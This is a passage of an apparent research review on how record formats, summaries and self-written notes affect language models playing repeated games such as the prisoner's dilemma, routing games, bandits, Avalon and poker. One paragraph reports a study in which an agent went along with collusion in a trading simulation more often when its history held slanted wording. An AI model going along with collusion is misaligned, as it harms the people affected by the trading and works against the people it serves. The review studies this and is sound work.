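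If all 18 take the bridge, though, each loses 360 points and keeps only 40. Each would have kept 100 if they had ignored the bridge and split evenly. This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road leaves every driver worse off. The incentives are like those of the prisoner's dilemma, with taking the bridge as defection.

### Eight versions of the record

Goodyear and colleagues varied the record in three ways, with two options for each, and tested all eight combinations. The record showed either everyone's past choices or only the agent's own. It gave either the agent's payoff in each round or its regret, which is how many more points its best alternative would have earned. It came either as a full transcript or as what they call a summary.

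A driver can learn much more from regret than from a payoff. Suppose 17 drivers take the upper road and one takes the lower. Each of the 17 keeps 20 points, but would have kept 170 by being the only one to switch roads. A payoff of 20 shows that the round went badly, while a regret of 150 also shows how much better the other road would have been.

The table gives the average number of drivers, out of 18, who took the bridge.

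| Record shows | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices, own payoff | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own choices, own payoff | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's choices, own regret | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own choices, own regret | 17.5 | 17.7 |

In equilibrium, all 18 players take the bridge. The human groups averaged 14.8, so GPT-4o came closer to equilibrium than people did in half of the formats. The summary made a large difference in three of the four rows and almost none in the last.

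The result in the last row makes sense because a driver who takes the bridge always has a regret of 0, and one who takes another route always has a regret of at least 30. An agent that sees only its own routes and regrets can find the best route by looking for the zeros, and its old replies seem to do little harm when the best route is that easy to find.

In the game without the bridge, the average number of drivers on each road was close to nine in almost every format, but the number swung widely between rounds. With full transcripts, only about 15% of drivers were on the emptier road in a typical round, so about 15 of the 18 were on the other. With summaries, the share was about 40%. Average regret with summaries was four to five times lower in this game and close to zero in the bridge game. Agents with summaries also changed routes less often in both games.

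One would expect these swings when 18 copies of the same model react to the same information. If the upper road was crowded in the last round and every copy avoids it, the lower road becomes crowded instead.

### What the summary leaves out

In the example prompts, the "summary" still lists every round, with the agent's choice, its payoff or regret, and the number of drivers on each route where the format includes it. This report therefore calls it a round table. The experiment doesn't test what happens when a record loses information about the game.

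The summary drops the agent's own replies, which were long because every prompt asked the agent to think step by step. It also changes the layout. In the transcript, each new message reports only the previous round, so the earlier results are scattered through the conversation with a reply after each. The summary lists all the results together in the latest message.

Either change could explain the difference. Goodyear and colleagues noticed that agents with transcripts often reasoned from the last round alone, which fits the layout, since the newest message contains only that round. Old replies could also have kept earlier mistakes in view. An experimenter could test the two changes separately by keeping the chat format but cutting each old reply down to the route chosen, or by printing the old replies below a complete table of the rounds.

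Separate evidence suggests that an agent's own past words affect its decisions. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) replayed saved decisions from a simulation of about 120 trading days in which an agent could go along with collusion or refuse. The agent went along in 18.3% of cases when all the wording was neutral. When the history contained slanted wording but the current request was neutral, the figure averaged 40.7%. That history included the agent's own replies, and when the researchers rewrote its past refusals to look like agreement, it went along more often. They couldn't say which feature of the replies was responsible.

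### Equilibrium play without tracking

These results don't establish that GPT-4o keeps better track of a game when it gets a table of the rounds, because an agent could reach the equilibrium in either game without reading the record.

In the bridge game, the best route follows from the costs stated in the rules, so an agent could ignore the history, take the bridge in all 40 rounds and match the equilibrium perfectly. An agent that remembered everything might stay off the bridge, hoping the others would too, because they would all earn more that way. Agents with summaries generally earned less in this game than agents with transcripts.

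If each of the 18 drivers in the two-road game tossed a coin to choose a road, on average about 41% of them would be on the emptier one, which is roughly the share seen with summaries. Drivers who tossed a coin once and then never switched roads would do equally well on this measure and would also look perfectly stable.

The trend over time is better evidence that the record had an effect. Goodyear and colleagues measured how far each round was from equilibrium. In the two-road game, that distance shrank steadily over the rounds when agents received summaries, but showed no consistent trend when they received transcripts. Since the rules in the prompt never changed, the growing record is the most likely cause. However, it may only have led agents to repeat their own last route more often, which would also make play settle down, whether or not they understood the traffic.

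The agents' written reasoning suggests another kind of error, in which they seem to read the latest round correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Goodyear and colleagues looked at one agent's last-round answer for each format and game. In the two-road game, one agent with a transcript expected many drivers to leave the crowded upper road for the lower one, and then chose the lower road itself. In the bridge game, another avoided every route that began on a crowded stretch and favoured the empty lower road, although the bridge would still have given a higher payoff. These are single examples, and asking the agents factual questions, such as how many drivers took the upper road in round 12, would have tested tracking more directly.

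The design is also flawed because agents were told in every prompt that they would learn how many drivers had chosen each route, but in the formats with only the agent's own choices, they never received that information.

### Tables, narratives and statistics

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a newer paper, Ye, Cao and colleagues varied how the record was written while keeping its content nearly constant. Two copies of the same model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 games per condition. The harness presented past rounds either as a table or as sentences such as "In round 1, you chose Cooperate and the opponent chose Defect". It could add statistics to either version: each player's cooperation rate, total and average payoffs, and how many rounds ended in each of the four outcomes.

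The table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, compared with a plain table.

| Format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with statistics | −1.3 | +2.7 | +10.7 | +1.0 |
| Narrative | −6.2 | +0.2 | +9.0 | +0.5 |
| Narrative with statistics | −4.3 | +2.5 | +13.8 | +0.5 |

Only the differences for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. The largest, 6.2 points, is about 0.6 rounds per game. Gemini's differences were bigger, but its games varied so much that these could be due to chance, and 30 games were too few to tell whether the format matters for Gemini. If Gemini's differences are real, they run in the opposite direction from GPT-5.2's, so no single format makes every model more cooperative.

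The wording of the players' instructions mattered far more. Ye and colleagues gave both players the same strategic persona, which told them to maximise their long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. When they wrote it as two sentences, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds. When they wrote it as a list of bullet points with almost the same content, cooperation fell to 23.0%, a drop of 75.2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 77.7 points. (Anyone who suspects that lists as such make models hostile should note that a third version, laid out as a small table, lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 1.2 points.)

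How much the format seems to matter also depends on the opponent. Adding statistics to the narrative changed Claude Haiku's cooperation by 2.3 points when it played a copy of itself. Across four scripted opponents, including tit-for-tat and one that always defected, the average change was 11.4 points. The second figure averages the changes regardless of direction, so chance differences can't cancel out and some of the gap may be noise. Still, when two copies settle into a routine, the record contains much the same information in any format, while an opponent that plays at random leaves the model more to work out.

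The harness recorded a defection whenever it failed twice to parse a reply, so a history format that made replies harder to parse would appear to reduce cooperation.

### Why one study found large effects and the other small ones

Goodyear and colleagues found that the format could more than double the number of agents on the equilibrium route, while Ye and colleagues found that it hardly mattered for most models. These results are compatible because the two experiments changed different things. All four formats in the prisoner's dilemma left out the model's earlier replies, so they were all round tables in the sense used here, even those written as sentences. Nobody has shown whether GPT-5.2 would play differently with a full transcript of the same games.

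The length of the game also matters. After nine rounds of a two-player game, a model has only 18 moves to read, so statistics save it little work. After 39 rounds of the traffic game, a transcript contains 39 pieces of step-by-step reasoning. The traffic game also has 18 players, and when identical agents all slightly prefer the same road, they cause a traffic jam. In a two-player game, the same slight preference might change one move in ten.

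The two studies also used different models. GPT-4o was released in 2024 and has no built-in reasoning stage, though the prompts asked it to reason. GPT-5.2 is more than a year newer. The format affected GPT-5.2 less, perhaps because it reads the history better, but the game, the length and the formats also differed, so the two studies can't establish that.

### Totals in bandit problems

Neither study replaced the list of rounds with totals. The best evidence on totals comes from multi-armed bandits, which are slot-machine problems where the order of past results doesn't matter. A harness can therefore reduce a record of any length to how often the player has chosen each action and that action's average reward.

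*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in this way. In the main task, the model chose among five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. A good player has to try all the buttons often enough to find the best one and then mostly stay with it. Only GPT-4 did this reliably, and only when the prompt gave counts and averages in place of the list, included a hint that exploring is useful, and instructed the model to reason before answering.

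To see what the totals contributed, Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced them with the plain list and left the rest of that prompt unchanged. With the list, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of 12% of 200-round games (about five of 40), compared with 3% (about one of 40) with totals. The typical reward was a little higher with the list. They argue that the failures would reduce rewards more in longer games, because a player that has stopped pressing the best button can't discover its mistake.

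Totals alone didn't help. Without the hint and the reasoning, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in five of ten games with the list and in six of ten with totals. But it pressed the button with the highest average so far in 99% of rounds with totals, compared with 52% with the list. Printing the averages evidently made that button easy to find, and GPT-4 then pressed it so consistently that it stopped exploring the others. GPT-4 grasped the record better with totals but played no better, which is another reason not to judge a model's tracking by its results.

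*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) later tested more models on 16 bandit tasks, scoring each model by how often it earned significantly more than other combinations of model and method. Running totals raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45.5% to 60.0% and that of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 27.7% to 34.8%, but the score of the small Gemma 9B model fell from 10.5% to 5.3%. A standard bandit algorithm, which takes only a few lines of code, scored 90.6%.

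Fine-tuning can reverse the ranking. When Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on games played by that algorithm, the version trained and tested on plain lists scored 65.6%, compared with 28.3% for the version that worked from computed statistics. A plain list may be better to train on, even if it is hard for a model to use without fine-tuning.

In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) removed exploration from the task by giving the model a finished list of results for five buttons and asking which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the list grew and as the top two averages came closer together. GPT-5 mini answered correctly every time. Some of the 2024 failures therefore probably happened because the models could not add up the record, and for this simple task newer models no longer need the totals worked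 out for them.

Totals can still help a recent mid-sized model, even when the record is very short. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3 32B three options and ten turns, and limited its reasoning to 150 tokens. They measured the reward it missed as a share of the most it could have missed. When the options had meaningless names, replacing the list of past turns with totals reduced that share from 23% to 16% in one scenario and from 38% to 15% in another. The list never had more than nine entries, so difficulty with long texts can't explain the improvement. The totals may have helped by showing which options the model had chosen zero times. It tried all three options in every game with totals, but only about two with the list.

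Here too, other wording had a larger effect than the format of the history. When Austin and colleagues named the worst option "Highest Reward" and the best one "Lowest Reward", Qwen3 missed between 71% and 90% of the possible reward, depending on the scenario, even when it was given running totals.

### When totals lose something

Nie and colleagues offer a definition of a good summary. They call a way of writing the history sufficient if

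[lowest possible REG/T with the summary] − [lowest possible REG/T with the full record] → 0 as T → ∞,

where T is the number of rounds and REG is the total reward a player is expected to miss compared with always choosing the best action. In other words, the best conceivable player would lose nothing in the long run by having only the summary. The definition says nothing about how well an actual language model will use it, and it allows losses in the early rounds as long as they fade from the average.

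Counts and averages are enough for a simple bandit, or for an opponent that cooperates with a fixed probability. If the opponent reacts to the player's moves, these totals can hide how its choices depend on what the player did earlier.

Suppose a player repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects twice, and the totals show roughly equal numbers of CC, CD, DC and DD. Either tit-for-tat or an opponent that tosses a coin could produce those totals, but the player should usually cooperate with tit-for-tat and always defect against the coin-tosser. With a list of rounds, the player could soon tell them apart, because tit-for-tat always repeats the player's previous move. To preserve that information in the totals, the harness would also have to count how often the opponent cooperated after each outcome.

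*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) used a reduced record containing only the count of each outcome and the previous round's moves. That is enough to play any memory-one strategy or the usual form of grim trigger, which depends only on whether the other player has ever defected. But the record doesn't contain enough information to work out how the opponent responds.

Totals can also mislead, as they do in one of the sample prompts, from a game in which both players choose H or T. The prompt lists five occurrences of TT and none of HH, but then gives H as both players' choice in the previous round. The counts evidently stop one round short, although the prompt presents them as covering the current game. The cumulative score in the prompt by Fontana and colleagues had a similar defect, because it covered only the visible rounds. A model that reads such totals correctly will still get the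 history wrong because of the error in the harness.

Outside simple bandits, any short summary of the history may lose information. Harris and Slivkins also tested such summaries on tasks in which the best action depends on a set of numbers that changes every round. The summaries kept only the most similar past rounds, averaged over groups of similar rounds, or did both. On a small task with 4,000 past rounds, too many to fit into its prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in roughly 80% to 90% of cases with these summaries. On a larger task, GPT-4o reached about 60% with the best summary and was close to guessing with the worst. Linear regression, a simple statistical method, did better in both tasks. The results suggest that the choice of what to keep matters a great deal.

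Letting the model compute its own statistics avoids that choice. GPT-4 with a Python interpreter did better than GPT-5.2 without one on a small task of this type. But the experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without the interpreter.

### Checking whether a result depends on the format

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers routinely test such choices before drawing conclusions from a simulation. Their checklist, called TRAILS, separates changes in how a prompt describes a set-up from changes in the set-up itself. Rewriting the same history from a table to a narrative changes the description, while shortening the history window changes the set-up because it affects what the player can know.

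An accompanying form, the Social Simulation Audit Card, has five steps. Researchers state their claim, list the choices it might depend on, and fix in advance how much the result may change before the claim fails. They then vary those choices and report the effects, and finally limit the claim to the conditions where it held. The possible verdicts are robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, and inconclusive.

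If the researchers had decided to tolerate a change of ten points in how often two copies of a model cooperate, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate would count as stable across all four memory formats, but not when the persona was rewritten as bullet points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the memory test would be inconclusive, because the estimated change exceeds ten points but might be due to chance.

This kind of audit can show that a result depends on the format, but even when the result is stable across formats, the model may have misread the history. For example, a model that always overlooks the opponent's first defection could do so in both a table and a narrative, and its cooperation rate would then appear robust.

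## Notes and summaries that models write for themselves

Some harnesses have the model describe past rounds in its own words and include that description in later prompts. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), models played a nine-round resource game called Port of Mars. They played weakly with the full history and inconsistently without it, so the researchers had each player carry its own written plans from round to round.

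A table of rounds written by the harness contains every move. But when the model summarizes the history itself, it chooses what to keep, and the harness may then discard the original. Without the original, the model can't check its summary, so it will treat any mistake in it as fact in every later round. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which describes a harness for the negotiation game Diplomacy, warns the model in the prompt that it won't see the full negotiation log when it chooses its moves, so its summary has to include the key information.

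### When a note replaces the record

Suppose a model plays a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat opponent that defects by mistake in rounds 2 and 4. The model cooperates in the first five rounds and then writes a note, and the harness deletes the record of those rounds.

| Note after round 5 | What the note preserves |
|---|---|
| "Defected in rounds 2 and 4 only" | Every move by the other player |
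| "Defected twice in five rounds" | The count, but not the timing |
| "The opponent defects often" | Neither |

The last note is a fair description after round 5, when the other player has defected in 2 of 5 rounds (40%). If the model keeps cooperating, this falls to 2 of 20 (10%) by round 20. The model could have updated a count as the game went on, but "often" doesn't include one.

The note can also become true because the model acts on it. If the model defects from round 6 onward because of the note, it earns 5 points in that round and 1 point in each of the other 14, for a total of 19 instead of the 45 it would have earned by cooperating. The other player retaliates in every round from round 7 and has defected 16 times by the end. A model that compared its note with the recent rounds would find that they support it.

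### Four ways to keep notes

The simplest design is a reflection after each game. The harness shows the model how the game ended, asks the model what it should learn, and adds the answer to the next prompt. Reflexion, an influential method from 2023, does this after each failed attempt at a task. *Honest Lying* (2026) distinguishes false reflections from ordinary made-up answers because the model stores the reflections and acts on them in later attempts.

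A model that keeps a running diary updates its notes during play. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) gave each model a notebook of up to 16,000 characters. After every hand, the model received a summary of that hand and either rewrote the notebook or left it unchanged. The Diplomacy harness also asks the model to summarize its relationship with every other player using one of five labels: enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally.

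A third design stores lessons as separate entries and searches them later. In *TradeWar* (2026), a trade negotiation game, the harness selects entries about the relevant partner and product, then ranks them by how well the deals turned out. The model writes the lessons, but software updates the numbers in memory.

A harness can also compress the history automatically when the prompt is nearly full. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this by instructing the model to write a concise handoff summary with the progress so far, key decisions, remaining steps and any critical data. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction. In a repeated game, the model would have to decide whether the exact sequence of moves counts as critical data.

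### Reputations in repeated Avalon

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) studied reflections in The Resistance: Avalon, a game of hidden roles. Most players are good and try to complete three missions, while an evil minority, whose members usually know one another, tries to sabotage them. The evil side can also win at the end by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows the identities of most or all of the evil players. Every player was a copy of GPT-5.1.

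After each game, the harness revealed all the roles, and each player wrote two or three sentences about its performance and a brief observation about every other player. In later games, each player received its last three self-assessments and its accumulated observations about the others. Of the 188 games, 50 formed one series with the same five players. Another 120 games, with five to ten players, were split evenly between playing with memory and playing without it. The remaining 18 varied how much the models reasoned.

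The notes seem to have affected play. In the 50-game series, Ellawela found 105 references to past games in the players' discussions. By game 20, Alice and Diana had received the most favourable descriptions, and Bob and Eve the fewest. In the remaining 30 games, Alice and Diana together got 150 places on approved teams, while Bob and Eve got 103.

But a good reputation didn't make a player more likely to be good in the next game, because the harness assigned roles at random each time. The players also knew the roles when they wrote their observations. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. Ellawela interprets such differences as a sign that the models recognised different behaviour, but the models may have chosen the word because they knew Bob's role. A player could also have earned a better reputation just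 by being assigned the good role more often.

The evil side won 40 of the 60 games with memory and 48 of the 60 without. Memory may have helped the good side, but a difference this small could be due to chance. Ellawela didn't check the observations against the game logs, so the study measures whether notes influence play and winning, not whether they are accurate.

### Lessons from finished games in MEMO

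Small differences early in a game can change everything that follows, so a model's win rate may vary widely when researchers repeat an experiment. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tried to reduce this instability by building up lessons across games. Their method has four steps:

1. The harness creates eight versions of the player's instructions and tests each in 50 games against the same model with its default prompt.
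2. The model reviews a sample of finished games and writes lessons, such as clarifications of the rules or strategic advice.
3. It adds new lessons to a shared memory bank and merges similar ones. If a new lesson contradicts an old one, it removes both.
4. The harness keeps the best instructions, creates new versions, and gives lessons from the bank to three quarters of the players. Some games restart from rarely seen positions, which the researchers call replay.

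The whole process runs five times, for 2,000 games in total. The final instructions and lessons then stay fixed while the model plays against three other models.

Across five games of negotiation, cards and board play, GPT-4o mini's average win rate rose from 25.1% to 49.5%. Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 20.9% to 44.3%, or 45.0% in the conference version of *MEMO*. For GPT-4o mini, the standard deviation between runs fell from 44.9% of the average win rate to 6.4%. These figures are rough because they come from only three runs of the method. The standard deviation measures how much results vary between repeated experiments, not whether a player responds consistently throughout one game.

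Xie and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on three of the games, using GPT-4o mini. "Tournament" refers to testing and selecting the instructions.

| Parts used | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8% |
| Tournament | 27.1% |
| Memory bank | 34.2% |
| Tournament and replay | 41.6% |
| Tournament and memory bank | 48.1% |
| All three | 50.2% |

The memory bank added 21 points when used with the tournament alone, but fewer than 9 when replay was also in use. More than half of the 21-point gain came from the card game Briscola. Simply asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step raised its win rate in that game from 0.3% to 30.4%, so some of the improvement may have come from better general instructions.

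Xie and colleagues didn't score the lessons for accuracy. A lesson such as "opponents always fold to a large bet" can win games if it is true most of the time. Under the rule for contradictions, a false new lesson can also remove a true old one. A lesson that helps one model may harm another. GPT-4o mini's instructions and lessons raised Grok 4 Fast's win rate by 23 points in a negotiation game but lowered it by 8 points in Briscola.

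### Checking notes against actual play

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) checked whether models' notes were correct. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 20 sessions of up to 100 poker hands each, and they could keep a file of notes in 10 of the sessions. The researchers compared 56 descriptions of opponents with how those opponents had played relative to the rest of the table. Only 55.4% were right about which way the opponent differed, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

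Players who differed more from the average did tend to get more emphatic descriptions (correlation 0.36). But this correlation measures only the size of the difference, so an emphatic description could still have the direction wrong. The players were also all copies of one model, so there may have been few lasting differences to notice.

Lin and Hou conclude that agents need memory to form models of their opponents. But they judged this from the notes files, which the agents without memory were forbidden to create. The chip totals also can't show whether notes helped players win, because in each session all three players could keep notes or none could.

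Singla and colleagues tested whether notes from an earlier tournament helped three models win. The models played ten sessions with the notes and ten matching sessions with empty notebooks. With the notes, GPT-5.4's result was 115 chips per session higher, but Kimi K2's was 109 lower and Claude Opus 4.6's was 43 lower. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the test didn't measure whether the notes were correct.

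### Notes compared with the full record

*S3Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared self-written notes with full histories in seven games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gained 3 and the cooperator lost 1. Models played 30 practice games against opponents with fixed strategies. Later prompts included either the records of these games, cut if they grew too long, or tips the model had written about them. Both versions also included the full record of the current game.

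The table gives average scores in the test games, which took place before, during and after practice.

| Model | Full practice history | Model's own tips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.2 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.4 | 13.4 |
| o3-mini | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.2 | 14.4 |

Three of the seven models scored higher with tips than with full histories. Shi and colleagues nevertheless report an average advantage for tips in this game, because they measured improvement relative to each model's starting score. Without GPT-5.5, the average slightly favours full histories.

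GPT-5.5 advised always defecting when the payoffs consistently favour defection, as they always do in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Shi and colleagues list this advice as a successful summary. Following it scores 30 points against an opponent that always cooperates, but only 3 against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation would score 20.

The history that the models later summarised also included their own predictions. With each move, the model estimated how many points it would earn, and the harness stored the estimate. In the dilemma, only 66.5% of the estimates were right about whether a move would earn any points. The model made them before it knew the opponent's move, so the wrong ones were failed predictions rather than misreadings.

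*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) found little difference between giving models searchable summaries, searchable full text or the complete past conversation. But its prisoner's dilemma games had at most six rounds, so there was little history to lose. It also judged the players by how often both defected, and players can defect without remembering earlier rounds.

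### Losses from repeated rewriting

A summary can lose many details over repeated rewrites, even if each rewrite is good. Suppose a model rewrites its notes every five rounds of a 100-round game, and each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail. The detail then has about a 36% chance of surviving all 20 rewrites. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will build up even faster when the original is gone, because a mistake in one summary affects the next. If the harness keeps the original, the model can look up the missing detail.

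*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions. When it updated the lessons after every puzzle, its accuracy on the same 19 puzzles fell to 52.6% after ten passes. Accuracy stayed at 100% when it wrote the lessons from all the same solutions at once, so the drop came from how the model updated its notes.

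Newer models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own notes over 400 steps of a similar task.

| Model | No notes | Best score with notes | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then got worse, although Claude Sonnet 5 still did better than it had without notes. Zhang and colleagues found that models combined unrelated experiences, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew general rules from a narrow set of examples. In a repeated game, for instance, a model could shorten its note that an opponent "defects after I defect" to "defects".

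These puzzles measure whether notes remain useful, not how many facts they retain. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested recall of facts after a single compression. The model answered 40% of the questions correctly and said the information was missing for the other 60%. A player that must reply "Cooperate" or "Defect" can't report that information is missing.

### A misleading note beside a correct record

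A bad note can affect a model's decision even when the model also has the original record. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) had 11 recent models choose between two tools, using an accurate log of how often each had worked. In the key test, the better tool had just failed by chance, and the model had written a lesson about the failure. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the latest result and the lesson. It chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when it received an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

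The lessons had much less effect when the log included a statement that failures were independent. They clearly affected six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but had at most a small effect on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The task wasn't a game against another player, but an accidental defection in such a game could lead to the same kind of mistake.

Changing how the model writes its notes can help. When Nakayashiki used the same instructions after successes and failures and allowed the model to conclude that nothing needed to change, the rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) prompts the model to support each key decision with an observation and to state when a lesson applies and when it doesn't. In the invented game, such a note might read "defected in rounds 2 and 4, both times after I had cooperated", which a later reader could check if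 the harness had kept the record.

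## Why memory errors can look like strategic dispositions

A researcher usually sees a misread entry or a faulty note only through the moves it leads to. Sometimes a player that misreads the record produces exactly the same pattern of moves as a player with a different strategy, and the researcher can't tell them apart by running more rounds of the same game.

### Forgiveness from misreading

Suppose a player follows tit-for-tat but misreads each defection as cooperation, independently, with probability a, and makes no other errors. It always cooperates after its opponent cooperates. After its opponent defects, it cooperates with probability a and retaliates with probability 1 − a. Its probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD (its own move first) are therefore 1, a, 1 and a, the same as those of generous tit-for-tat with forgiveness probability q = a.

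One of Affonso's scripted opponents was a generous tit-for-tat player that forgives 10% of defections. A strict tit-for-tat player that misses one defection in ten would be indistinguishable from it.

A player can also be both generous and error-prone. If it forgives the defections it does notice with probability g, then

P(cooperate after a defection) = a + (1 − a)g.

If a player cooperates after 10% of its opponent's defections, it could be overlooking 10% of them and forgiving none, or overlooking none and forgiving 10%. It could also be overlooking 5% and forgiving 5.3% of the rest. More data would make the 10% estimate more precise but wouldn't show how much of it comes from overlooking defections and how much from forgiving them.

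Memory errors limit what researchers can learn from a test proposed in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*. People in that study cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners, while most of the open models tested showed no such drop. The paper attributes this to "strong default tendencies toward cooperation" and suggests comparing how often models and people cooperate after a partner cooperates or defects. Those rates would show whether a model responds to its partner at all, but a model that often cooperates after a defection may have failed to track the defection.

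Other errors produce other patterns. The table gives the probability of cooperation for a tit-for-tat player that makes one kind of error.

| Error | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads defection as cooperation with probability a | 1 | a | 1 | a |
| Reads cooperation as defection with probability b | 1 − b | 0 | 1 − b | 0 |
| Swaps the two players' moves with probability s | 1 | s | 1 − s | 0 |
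| Loses the entry with probability m and then cooperates | 1 | m | 1 | m |

A player that always swaps the two columns (s = 1) repeats its own last move in every round, so a researcher could mistake the mix-up for self-imitation. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* models a related confusion among people who play several games at once, in which a player sometimes attributes what happened in one game to another.

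The last row depends on what the player does when it can't recall the previous move. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* models forgetting as a return to a basic behaviour. A player that returns to cooperation looks forgiving, and one that returns to defection looks hostile.

### Two players who misread each other

Now suppose that two tit-for-tat players each misread the other's last move with probability e, in either direction. Let p_n be the probability that a player cooperates after n rounds. It will cooperate in the next round if the other player cooperated and it reads this correctly, or if the other player defected and it misreads this:

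p_{n+1} = (1 − e)p_n + e(1 − p_n) = e + (1 − 2e)p_n.

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives p_{n+1} − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p_n − 1/2), so the distance from 1/2 shrinks by the same factor each round. Both players start by cooperating, so p_0 = 1 and

p_n = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2e)^n.

With an error rate of 2%, each player has about an 83% chance of cooperating after 10 rounds and a 51% chance after 100. Cooperation averages 92% over the first ten rounds of a 100-round game and 51% over the last ten. Neither player has changed its rule, but an observer could easily conclude that they had lost trust in each other. In the long run, all four outcomes become equally common, and each player averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3.

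If only one of the two players misreads moves, cooperation takes twice as long to decline, but it declines for both. After 100 rounds, each cooperates with a probability of about 56%, so the player that has read every move correctly looks just as hostile as the one that hasn't.

The direction of the errors matters too. If both players only misread defections as cooperation, they never start defecting, so the error never appears. If they only misread cooperation as defection, again at 2%, the probability of cooperating falls to 13% after 100 rounds because no error restores cooperation.

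Genuine forgiveness limits the damage from misread moves. If both players misread 2% of moves, whether cooperations or defections, and forgive 10% of the defections they see, each cooperates in about 87% of rounds in the long run, compared with 50% if they forgive none. A player that knows errors are likely therefore has a good strategic reason to forgive.

### Noise in game theory

Game theorists have long known that errors harm tit-for-tat, but they have mostly studied errors in carrying out a move. According to *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, most of that work assumed that players remember the past perfectly.

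An error in carrying out a move leaves both players with the same record of what happened, but after a misreading they act on different histories and neither knows it. This makes some remedies less useful, such as contrite tit-for-tat, which cooperates after its own accidental defection to prevent a feud. A player that has misread the record doesn't know that it has anything to make up for.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how people respond when moves are carried out incorrectly. They had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In most sessions, the computer reversed one in eight choices. It told players when it had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

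When errors could occur and the payoffs made sustained cooperation possible, players cooperated in 63% to 77% of rounds that followed a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in comparable games without errors. Many players said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. They had noticed the defection but treated it as a possible accident, as GPT-4 may have done when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. A language model that cooperates after a defection may be doing the same, or it may have missed the defection.

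### Strategies that use more of the record

The same error rate affects some strategies far more than others. Suppose the other player has cooperated in all 99 rounds so far, and the model has an independent 0.5% chance of misreading each entry it needs. The table shows how likely the model is to defect by mistake in round 100.

| Strategy | Defects if it sees | Chance of a mistaken defection |
|---|---|---|
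| Always cooperate | Never defects | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | A defection in the last round | 0.5% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Defections in both of the last two rounds | 0.0025% |
| Majority rule | Defections in at least half of all rounds | Practically 0% |
| Grim trigger | A defection in any round | 39% |

If a model has a 0.5% chance of misremembering each of 99 past rounds, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995^99, or about 39%, and a single error can change the decision under grim trigger. The majority rule uses just as many entries, but it would usually take dozens of errors to change its decision. A few errors are enough only when the other player has cooperated in close to half the rounds.

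The risk of a mistaken defection over a whole game depends on whether the errors persist. If a model playing grim trigger rereads the record each round and makes new errors each time, it is more likely than not to have defected by mistake by round 18, and almost certain to have done so before round 100. If it misreads the same entries the same way every round, the chance of a mistaken defection by round 100 is 39%.

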